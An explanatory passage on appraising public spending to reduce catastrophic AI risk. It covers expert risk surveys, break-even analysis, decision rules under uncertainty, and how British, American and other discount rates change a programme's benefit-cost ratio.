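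Shulman and Thornley propose counting what present citizens would pay to help humanity survive. Many people would pay something even if they gained nothing personally, and an appraisal could include that amount like any other benefit. In one American precedent, the Justice Department supported a rule on disabled access by citing what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow humanity to recover. In Britain, £5 each would come to £345 million a year, more than three times the annual cost of the illustrative programme.

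A common objection to counting altruism is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, so the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for the refuges, so they bear no cost that would cancel the benefit.

They also think this compromise would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a full longtermist policy would, because the most effective measures, including AI safety work, already pass a cost-benefit test that counts only the lives saved now. They support this claim with a sketch that positions each measure only provisionally. The claim is plausible for the first few billion dollars. If it is right, the dispute over future people affects how large an AI safety budget should become much more than whether to have one.

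The £5 would be hard to measure. The survival of civilisation has no market price, so the figure would have to come from surveys, and people's answers on this subject depend on how the question is framed. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

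## Unknown probabilities and break-even analysis

The illustrative programme's £1,725 million benefit comes from an assumed cut of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. That assumption combines two unknowns that people often fail to distinguish.

> Fall in probability = chance of the catastrophe without the programme × share of that chance the programme removes

Spending that removes one hundredth of a 1% risk of catastrophe lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and so does spending that removes one thousandth of a 10% risk. Public argument about AI risk is mostly about the probability of catastrophe, nicknamed "p(doom)". An appraisal also needs the share of that risk the spending would remove, for which there is far less evidence.

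### How likely is a catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and tests predictions, runs a standing panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

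| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The row for 2050 is the most useful one here because this event closely resembles the illustrative catastrophe, which would occur in year 20. An analyst who thought the two futures equally likely would use about 3%. Experts on both sides said the columns differ because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow so large before smaller ones forced governments to act.

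*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher estimates for a much shorter period. It reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, who answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers over three rounds (the Delphi method). For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance of "catastrophic" harm by 2030 at 21.5% if nobody adds new safeguards. But harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States perhaps 160 times the $100 billion threshold. An appraiser who multiplied the 21.5% by 6.9 million British deaths would be combining the probability of one event with the damage from another.

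Groups of forecasters differ widely even about the same event. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was about 2% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on ordinary political and economic questions, and 12% among specialists in AI risk. A later project brought together 22 people from the two camps to debate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

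Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who answers. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a similar question among the audience at a public debate at Harvard, and attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

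The estimated value of a programme also depends on whether an official uses the mean or the median survey answer. The mean in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. An official who believes that any of the researchers could be right, and cannot tell which, should use the mean, while one who suspects that the highest answers are careless should use the median. If the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, using the mean makes it look about three times as valuable as using the median.

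Researchers can't yet check forecasts for 2100, but they can check how well similar people predict nearer events. A randomised trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus, some with the internet alone and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists, who knew most about the work, did worst, forecasting 40% for the AI group.

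Although experts were too quick to predict what people would manage to do with AI, they have also underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities. Most experts in an earlier study expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The trial used models that are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous current ones are. It does suggest that experts find it hard to work out how a model's abilities lead to events in the world, and an estimate of what a safety programme achieves depends on working that out.

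### What a given sum buys

Suppose a government institute tests new models. Its work can prevent a catastrophe only if several things go right in turn. The odds below are invented.

> Chance of a catastrophe: 1%
>
> × chance that it would come from a system the institute tests: 50%
>
> × chance that the tests would reveal the danger: 20%
>
> × chance that the developer would otherwise have missed it: 50%
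>
> × chance that the developer then fixes it: 50%
>
> × chance that no other system causes the catastrophe instead: 25%
>
> = 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000

Surveys inform only the first line. The others depend on how one institute and a handful of companies would behave in a situation that has never arisen, and errors in them multiply. If each of the five later figures were twice too high, the answer would be 32 times too high. Someone promoting the programme also has a motive to choose high figures at each step. The second unknown is therefore usually the less reliable part of the calculation.

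The share of the risk that a programme would remove also need not rise with the probability of catastrophe. Someone may think catastrophe very likely because the problem is hard to solve, in which case a modest programme would remove only a small share of a large risk. A high p(doom) is therefore a weaker argument for any particular budget than it looks.

The best estimates of risk reduction concern engineered disease, where researchers have asked about specific safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts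 to make influenza virus. That figure fell back to 0.4% if AI companies both stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and the law required firms selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Cutting the annual risk of 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points would save 850 expected lives a year, worth about £2.1 billion at £2.5 million each. That figure counts lives worldwide. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about seven of the lives saved each year would be in Britain, worth £18 million under the Treasury's rule on whose lives count. The study gives no cost for the safeguards, but someone could estimate it, because the software and staff time needed to screen an order are known. The forecast of the safeguards' effect is still a judgement by the same kind of experts who misjudged the laboratory trial.

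Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts how far safeguards would help. With "pragmatic mitigations", the estimated chance of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks. These are large effects, but the survey described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. The researchers kept the description short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have steered the answers. Each expert may therefore have imagined a different set of policies. More seriously for an appraiser, the researchers told the experts that the measures were cost-effective, which is what a cost-benefit analysis is supposed to find out.

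Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between developing stronger AI, serving customers and safety research, over the 18 months in which AI overtakes the best human experts. When the company shifts computing power from customers to safety, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. In both cases the shift removes about half of the danger that builds up over the period, because the model assumes the same rate at which research produces safety. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk. They show what would follow if safety research were as productive as the model assumes.

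Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even with a 1% risk of doom, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. They compare a world with the risk to one without it, so the result is the most society should pay for complete safety, which no one can currently provide.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone over the next decade and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that maximum, or 0.25 percentage points. He values each life at $10 million. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. When Jones varied the assumptions across 10 million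 simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline result in this draft, dated March 2025, seems inconsistent with its own inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. The spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model probably compares one year's cost with the benefit of all ten years of spending. If all ten years of cost were included, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best level of spending would be zero. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy about two dollars of benefit. Jones's method is sound, and so is his opening point that Americans value avoiding a 1% risk of death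 at about $100,000 each. But the baseline result does not support the claim that spending several per cent of GDP is justified.

His curve and Shulman and Thornley's assumption can be put on the same scale as the illustrative programme, at $1.33 to the pound.

| Assumption | Cut in risk per £1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones: a year's US GDP removes 0.25 points | 0.000012 points |
| Shulman and Thornley: $400 billion removes 0.1 points | 0.0003 points |
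| Illustrative programme | 0.01 points |

The illustrative programme is about 30 times as effective as the middle row and more than 800 times as effective as the top one. The gap could be reasonable, because the other two figures are averages over enormous sums, which in Shulman and Thornley's case go mostly to pandemic measures, and the first billion pounds in a small field should do more good than the three-hundredth. But all three numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured a reduction in catastrophic AI risk per pound or per dollar.

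### What the rules tell an analyst to do

Official guidance has several tools for uncertainty, some better suited to this problem than others. The Green Book's simplest suggestion is a central estimate with a range around it. It defines the central estimate as the most likely value, which is zero for the illustrative programme because it will almost certainly prevent nothing. A range covering nine-tenths of the possible outcomes would also contain only zero. HM Treasury warns that such ranges often miss "tail risks", which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic.

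The Treasury also allows an expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, as in the £1,725 million calculated for the programme. It is the only one of these measures that reflects a rare disaster, but it requires a probability, and the Treasury concedes that estimating one is "often challenging and subjective". For costly and risky proposals, the Treasury suggests simulations like Jones's, in which a computer draws many combinations of assumptions. These show how much the result depends on each assumption, but they do not make the assumptions more accurate. The share of simulations in which a programme succeeds still depends on the ranges the analyst chose.

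Sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time, is compulsory for the preferred option. Scenario analysis changes several together to describe a coherent future. An official could appraise an AI programme once for slow progress and once for rapid progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its experts. If the programme removes 0.5% of the risk, its undiscounted benefit is £863 million under slow progress and £4,313 million under rapid progress. It therefore fails the cost-benefit test if progress is slow and passes easily if progress is rapid. These two results are more useful to a minister than a single average, provided that someone also says how likely each future is.

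In the United States, OMB introduced formal probability analysis in the 2003 version of Circular A-4 for rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars. If a rule made AI developers spend that much on testing, the agency would have to describe the likely spread of costs and benefits instead of giving only a best guess. A-4 also encourages agencies to report break-even values where they cannot put a number on an important benefit.

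The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of its classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. It covers 89 risks and describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, according to BCI's summary, *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). This scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

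That is a sensible basis for deciding how many hospital beds or generators to keep ready, but it can mislead when used to value prevention. If an AI-assisted attack had a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.01% chance of killing 6.9 million, the larger outcome would account for 690 expected deaths and the smaller for only 100. A planner might still set the larger outcome aside as too unlikely, and the scenario would then leave out seven-eighths of the expected loss. It would leave out even more if the risk is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are less rare than experience suggests.

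### Break-even analysis

An official who cannot estimate a number can still work out how large it would have to be. The illustrative programme costs £1,000 million. Before discounting, it covers that cost if:

> Required fall in probability = cost ÷ (deaths × value per life)
>
> = £1,000m ÷ (6.9 million × £2.5m) = £1,000m ÷ £17,250,000m
>
> ≈ 0.0058 percentage points, or 1 in 17,250

With break-even analysis, analysts only have to judge whether the programme will reduce the risk by more than 1 in 17,250, which is easier than estimating how much it will reduce the risk. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), which adapts an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, presents the method as a way for analysts to help with a decision that the President and his appointees ultimately make.

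The threshold is more meaningful when expressed as a share of the total risk. The table uses estimates of that risk from the expert medians for 2050 and from the two groups in the adversarial debate, although those groups forecast a worse event over a longer period.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Whose estimate | Share the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics | 4.8% |
| 1% | Median expert, slow progress | 0.58% |
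| 5% | Median expert, rapid progress | 0.12% |
| 20% | Concerned group | 0.03% |

For the spending to break even, a sceptic would have to believe that £1 billion of British money could remove about a twentieth of the danger, which is a large effect to expect from a programme in a country that builds few of the leading models. Someone who accepts the expert median for slow progress would have to believe that it could remove one part in 170, which is believable but far from obvious. The invented odds for the testing institute gave 0.00625 points, just enough to break even. If its tests had an 18% chance of revealing the danger instead of 20%, it would fall short.

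The threshold also depends on every input from the earlier calculation. At the American value per life, it falls to 0.0014 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed everyone in Britain instead of a tenth of the population, it would fall to 0.00058 points, which is still above the risk reduction that either Jones's curve or Shulman and Thornley's average implies for £1 billion. Counting deaths in every country lowers it to about 1 in 2 million. Informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the spending would meet a threshold of 1 in 17,250, but at 1 in 2 million break-even analysis comes close to settling the matter, because a critic would have to argue that a billion pounds of competent work makes almost no difference.

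The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for years, for rules such as those on border documents and airport screening. Like AI catastrophes, large terrorist attacks are too rare to give a reliable frequency, and nobody can count the attacks that a rule deterred. The department adds up what a rule costs, chooses an attack size, and reports how often the rule would have to prevent an attack of that size to break even. A rule that costs $500 million a year breaks even against a $10 billion attack if it prevents one every 20 years.

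Critics object that the reader still has to guess whether the rule will prevent an attack every 20 years, and the department offers little evidence on that. The analyst also chooses the size of the attack. To break even, the same rule would need to prevent a $100 billion attack only once in 200 years, which sounds much easier, although an attack that size is also much rarer. A department that wants its rule to pass can keep assuming a larger attack until the threshold looks trivial.

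Break-even analysis has a further problem when an agency makes many rules. Ten rules could each break even by preventing the same attack once every 20 years. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they need to prevent ten attacks in that time, which may be more than terrorists would have attempted. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI safety spending by separately weighing the costs of AISI, the biosecurity initiative and a grant scheme for alignment research against the same catastrophe. To avoid this, they would add up the cuts in risk that all the programmes need to break even and judge whether the total is believable.

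As a safeguard, the Treasury requires officials to explain, from past evidence, whether the switching value is likely. They can look at other flood barriers when assessing a new one, but the illustrative programme has no record of catastrophes prevented. The explanation therefore has to rest on smaller facts, such as how often an institute's tests have found serious flaws that the developer had missed and then fixed. Break-even analysis is most useful here because an institute can use it to decide which facts to start collecting. Advocates who use it must also state a number that others can challenge.

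### Deciding without a probability

Some writers think that when probabilities are this uncertain, governments should stop calculating expected values and use another rule. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, who led the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama and generally favours cost-benefit analysis, argues in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that maximin can make sense when regulators cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and the cost of eliminating it is not too high.

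Those conditions fit some decisions about AI, such as whether to connect an untested system to the controls of nuclear weapons, but they do not fit a safety budget. The illustrative programme makes the catastrophe slightly less likely but does not rule it out. The worst outcome is therefore the catastrophe whether or not the programme is funded, and funding it adds a £1 billion expense. Strict maximin would reject the programme and every other measure that only reduces a risk. Sunstein's condition about cost also requires some estimate of probability, because whether £1 billion is too much to pay for safety depends on how likely the danger is.

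In robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysts start with the plans and test each one against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails and prefer one that does acceptably well in most futures, often one that can change as information arrives. A common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's outcome and that of the best plan for the same future. Gan uses regret to choose a fixed share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, committing early has little downside unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

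Someone has to choose which futures to consider, and that choice can change the decision. Suppose an official considers two for the illustrative programme, one in which it achieves nothing and one in which it cuts the risk by 0.01 points. Spending the money could cause a regret of £1,000 million, and not spending it a regret of £725 million, so an official who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would turn the programme down. If the cut in the second future is 0.02 points instead, the regret from not spending rises to £2,450 million and the official would fund the programme. The official has assigned no probabilities, but deciding that a cut of 0.02 points is plausible enough to include has much the same effect.

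A government could instead set a fixed limit on risk and require whoever creates the risk to stay below it. Industrial safety already works partly this way. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public living near a hazard. If AI had a 5% chance of killing a tenth of the population by 2050, each person's risk would average about 1 in 4,800 a year, roughly twice that limit. With a 1% chance, it would be 1 in 24,000, within the limit. Saeri and colleagues say many frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophic harm over five years intolerable. Their experts estimated that five kinds of AI risk would exceed that level even with mitigations.

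The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors. This would be a very loose limit if it lasted, since 1% a month comes to 11% over a year and 45% over five. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan points out that a regulator can guarantee both that monthly risk will stay under a ceiling and that development will not fall behind by more than a set time only if it knows the least that safety research can be relied on to achieve. The regulator therefore needs to estimate the risk to enforce a limit, and the effect of safety work to know whether anyone can meet it. Because the limit also doesn't take cost into account, a company just under it has no reason to make a cheap improvement, and one just over it must pay whatever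 compliance costs.

The last proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since sensible people ignore risks that small. Such a rule would stop one-in-a-million chances of saving trillions of future people from outweighing every other use of public money. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the spending. The illustrative programme cuts the risk by exactly 1 in 10,000, so it just passes Buffon's test. If the government split it into two programmes of £500 million, each cutting the risk by 1 in 20,000, the rule would value both at zero, even though the same staff would be doing the same work. The rule would also undervalue ordinary safety policy, because a safer road junction cuts each driver's yearly chance of death by far less than 1 in 10,000. And on most of the expert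 estimates, the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. One programme makes only a tiny difference to that chance, just as one soldier makes only a tiny difference to an army's chance of winning and one vaccination to the course of an epidemic.

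## The discount rate and long horizons

Discounting shrinks the illustrative programme's benefit more than its costs, because the benefit arrives in year 20 and the costs fall in years 1 to 10. At 3%, Britain's new rate, £1,000 in 20 years is worth £554 today. At 7%, the rate for American spending programmes, it is worth £258. The relative gap is far wider over 80 years, when £1,000 is worth £94 today at 3% and less than £5 at 7%.

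### The Ramsey rule

Governments that derive a discount rate from principles usually start with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. The rule compares an extra pound of consumption (the goods and services people use) in a future year with an extra pound today. The future pound may count for less because society cares less about later wellbeing, because people will be richer by then and gain less from an extra pound, or both.

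Suppose consumption per person grows at a steady rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is e^(gt) times today's level. Suppose also that when a person's consumption rises by 1%, the wellbeing they would get from one more pound falls by *μ*%. Finally, let the weight on wellbeing fall at a yearly rate *δ* simply because time passes. Then:

> Weight for coming later = e^(−δt)
>
> Weight for going to richer people = (e^(gt))^(−μ) = e^(−μgt)
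>
> Weight of a pound in year t = e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t)
>
> Discount rate: r = δ + μg

The first term, *δ*, is pure time preference. The second, *μg*, is the wealth effect, which depends on a forecast (*g*) and a value judgement (*μ*). If *μ* is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If *μ* is 1.25, it is worth about 42% as much. An official who uses a high *μ* is judging that society should be reluctant to take from people today to benefit richer people later.

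A society can therefore discount future pounds while caring equally about every generation, as long as it expects growth. If it expected people to become poorer, *g* would be negative and the wealth effect would raise the value of future benefits.

### Social preferences or market returns

A rate built in this way is a social time preference rate. The main alternative is the social opportunity cost, which is the return the money would have earned if left with private investors. Proponents of this alternative argue that a public project earning 4% makes the country poorer if a company could have earned 7% on the money taxed to fund it.

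Discounting public projects at the private rate of return helps guard against wasteful public investment, but it assumes that the taxes funding those projects displace private investment. Much of that money would otherwise have gone to ordinary household spending. Private returns also include compensation for risk, and sometimes profits from pollution or a monopoly. They do not reflect the preferences of people who will be alive in 80 years, because those people do not trade in today's markets.

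Britain used an opportunity cost approach until 2003, according to HM Treasury, and has used social time preference since. Some respondents to the latest review wanted to keep social time preference, including CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*.

American guidance uses both approaches. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for results at 7%, an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and at 3%, roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation. The 1992 version of Circular A-94 uses 7% as its main rate, down from the 10% used from 1972 to 1991 (OMB 2023).

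Bond yields are easy to observe but vary widely over time. OMB's real rate for 30-year borrowing was 3.2% in 2001 and −0.3% in 2021, and Vought puts it at 2.0% for 2026. An appraiser using these rates would have valued the same £1 of benefit 30 years away at 39p in 2001 and £1.09 in 2021.

Federal water projects use a discount rate based on market yields, but the rate can change by only a quarter of a percentage point a year. For fiscal 2026, the average yield on long-term Treasury securities, not adjusted for inflation, was 4.733%, which would have rounded to 4.75%. Because of the limit, the rate rose only from 3% to 3.25% (Federal Register, 2026). The limit keeps appraisals stable, but the rate no longer matches the market.

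### The British change from 3.5% to 3%

HM Treasury's old discount rate of 3.5% came from the Ramsey rule plus one percentage point for catastrophic risk. By 2026 the 2% growth forecast behind it was badly out of date. That forecast was the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999, and some departments were already assuming a different growth rate when they forecast the benefits of their own projects.

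Freeman and Groom (2026) revised the inputs to the discount rate in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. They surveyed interested groups, consulted academic experts and compared the result with market rates and other countries' guidance.

| Input | From 2003 | Review, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value as people grow richer, μ | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
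| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rate before the addition for risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

Slower growth explains little of the cut. On its own it would have lowered the rate by half a percentage point, but the higher *μ* offset most of that, so the wealth effect fell only from 2% to 1.875%. The disaster adjustment is as large as the whole net reduction. The risk component is still 1%, but it now represents systematic risk, the extent to which a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy.

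Freeman and Groom chose 1.25 partly for consistency. The Green Book already uses a similar number, 1.3, to give extra weight to benefits for people on low incomes. Freeman and Groom saw no good reason for the Treasury to treat inequality between generations differently from inequality between rich and poor today, so they recommended 1.25 for both.

Freeman and Groom also warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, and they chose 2% as the rate before any addition for risk because other evidence supported it. In June 2026 the real yield on British government bonds was 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over 20 and 30 years. The social-preference and financial-market approaches differ more on the addition for risk. Freeman and Groom could justify adding 0.5% based on social preferences or 1.9% based on financial markets, for total rates of about 2.4% and 3.9%. They compromised on a total of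 3%, partly because survey answers put the risk premium close to 1%.

A single official rate is misleadingly precise. Freeman and Groom give plausible ranges of 0% or 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 to 1.5 for *μ*, 1% to 1.75% for growth and −1% to 0% for the disaster adjustment. Before the addition for risk, the lowest values together give a rate of 0% and the highest give 3.1%.

The Treasury announced the 3% rate on 4 September 2026 as part of a plan to increase investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to revisit the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Freeman and Groom had suggested revisiting it sooner if growth forecasts changed substantially or real bond yields stayed negative for a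 long time.

The review recommends discount rates of 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, down from 3% and 2.5%. Ministers did not accept every recommendation in full, so an official should check the long-run rates in the Treasury's revised discounting guidance of 28 October before using the review's schedule in a business case.

### The programme at different rates

With costs and benefits discounted alike, the illustrative programme just passes at the new British rate:

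> Present value of costs = £100m a year for ten years at 3% = £853m
>
> Present value of benefits = £1,725m ÷ 1.03²⁰ = £955m
>
> Benefit-cost ratio = £955m ÷ £853m = 1.12

At the old rate of 3.5% the ratio is 1.04. The change would matter more if the value per life were the Health and Safety Executive's £2.264 million instead of £2.5 million. The ratio would then be 0.94 at 3.5% and 1.01 at 3%, so the October change would move the programme from just failing to just passing.

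Other governments would reach different results from the same costs and benefits. The European Commission's 2023 toolbox for impact assessments recommends a discount rate of 3%. Australian guidance from the same year uses 7%, with tests at 3% and 10%.

| Rules | Real discount rate | Programme's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2003 to October 2026 | 3.5% | 1.04 |
| UK, since October 2026 | 3% | 1.12 |
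| US spending, 1992 Circular A-94 | 7% | 0.63 |
| US regulation, 2003 Circular A-4 | 3% and 7% | 1.12 and 0.63 |
| US regulation, revoked 2023 Circular A-4 | 2%, falling in the distant future | 1.29 |
| European Commission | 3% | 1.12 |
| Australia | 7%, tested at 3% and 10% | 0.63, tested at 1.12 and 0.42 |

The programme breaks even at a discount rate of about 3.8%. An American agency that required companies to do the safety work by regulation would report one pass and one failure. An American agency that paid for the work itself would report a clear failure as its main result. The programme would also fail the Australian government's test, but would narrowly pass the British government's.

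These comparisons hold the value per life constant, which real appraisals would not do. At the American value of about £10.7 million, the ratio at a 7% discount rate is 2.7, so in this example the higher value per life more than offsets the higher discount rate.

People pay more for safety as they grow richer, so the value of preventing a death should probably be higher in year 20 than it is now. The British rules used to reflect this by discounting health effects at only 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would drop the special rate because they want the discount rate to reflect only timing and systematic risk. Officials would instead raise the money value of health each year and discount it at the ordinary rate. The review suggests growth of about 2% a year as an acceptable default until someone measures the link with income properly.

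If the value per life rises by 2% a year, the programme's ratio at the 3% rate goes from 1.12 to 1.66. If the value rises by 1.5% a year, in line with the review's growth forecast, the ratio is 1.51. Either adjustment raises the ratio far more than the half-point cut in the discount rate does. An official who applies the new 3% rate to a fixed value per life will understate the benefit of any programme whose main purpose is to prevent deaths decades from now.

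### Why the rate falls with time

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, and this uncertainty lowers the discount rate for distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1%, if growth is slow, or 4%, if growth is fast. An appraiser needs the average of the present values at these two rates, which is higher than the present value at the average rate of 2.5%.

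> £1 in year 100 at 1% = 37.0p
>
> £1 in year 100 at 4% = 2.0p
>
> Average = 19.5p, equivalent to a single rate of about 1.65%

For a benefit next year, the equivalent rate is almost exactly 2.5%. By year 100, 95% of the present value comes from the slow-growth future. The longer the horizon, the more the result depends on that future's lower discount rate.

Uncertainty about growth justifies a declining discount rate only if growth can stay low or high for a long time. If one year's growth doesn't help predict the next year's, good and bad years largely cancel out over a century. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. The possibility that the economy will settle into a different pattern of growth does justify one. Many of their survey respondents expected growth to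 fall gradually from 1.5% to 1% over the next hundred years.

The review therefore keeps declining rates, which the Green Book introduced in 2003 and many other governments copied, but makes them decline more slowly. The old British schedule was based on American interest rates. The new evidence supports a rate that falls by 0.75 percentage points over a century and hardly at all after that.

Each rate in the schedule applies only to the years in its own band. If the illustrative catastrophe came in year 80 instead of year 20, the sum would be:

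> £1,725m ÷ (1.03³⁰ × 1.025⁴⁵ × 1.0225⁵) = £1,725m ÷ 8.24 = £209m

The benefit-cost ratio is 0.25, with costs of £853 million. A constant 3% discount rate would give 0.19, so the declining schedule raises the benefit by nearly a third, but the programme still falls far short of breaking even.

The review advises against using a standard rate beyond 125 years because small errors in the rate compound. A difference of half a percentage point changes a present value by about 10% over 20 years, by 84% over 125 years and more than elevenfold over 500 years. Since no one can estimate the right rate to within half a point, a present value for the year 2526 would mostly reflect the error in the rate. Freeman and Groom want officials to do an explicit welfare analysis instead, estimating how well off people would be in each possible future.

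The Green Book has limited present value calculations to 125 years since 2018. This limit does little to reduce the weight given to distant generations, because discounting has already removed most of it by then. If a benefit of £1 million a year lasts for ever, and the review's final rate of 2.25% continues indefinitely, everything after year 125 makes up only about 5% of the total present value. Anyone who thinks the long-run future should dominate the decision has to challenge the discount rate, since extending the horizon would add little.

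### When short timelines make the rate secondary

Many arguments about discounting and catastrophe assume the danger is generations away, like much of the damage from climate change, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade. If the illustrative catastrophe came in year 5, money spent after that would be too late, so suppose the government spends the same £1 billion in five yearly payments of £200 million. The table shows the ratios for that case and for the original ten-year programme with a catastrophe in year 20 or year 80.

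| Discount rate | Year 5 | Year 20 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 1.66 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| UK review, 3% and falling | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Old UK schedule, 3.5% and falling | 1.61 | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| 7% throughout | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

For a catastrophe in year 5, the programme passes the cost-benefit test at every discount rate, and raising the rate from 2% to 7% lowers the benefit-cost ratio by a tenth. The same increase halves the ratio for a catastrophe in year 20 and divides it by about 36 for one in year 80.

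An official who expects advanced AI within five years should therefore spend little time on the discount rate. Forecasters disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of more than 100, and the evidence on how much a programme would reduce that chance is even weaker. The rate matters more if the danger is spread over the century, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid progress, which put half of this century's danger after 2050.

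Short timelines raise a difficulty for the Ramsey rule, because AI might also speed up growth. If consumption per person grew by 5% a year, the review's formula would give a discount rate of about 7.25%, and the ratio for a catastrophe in year 20 would fall to 0.61. It seems odd that a safety programme should look less worthwhile because the technology it guards against is more powerful.

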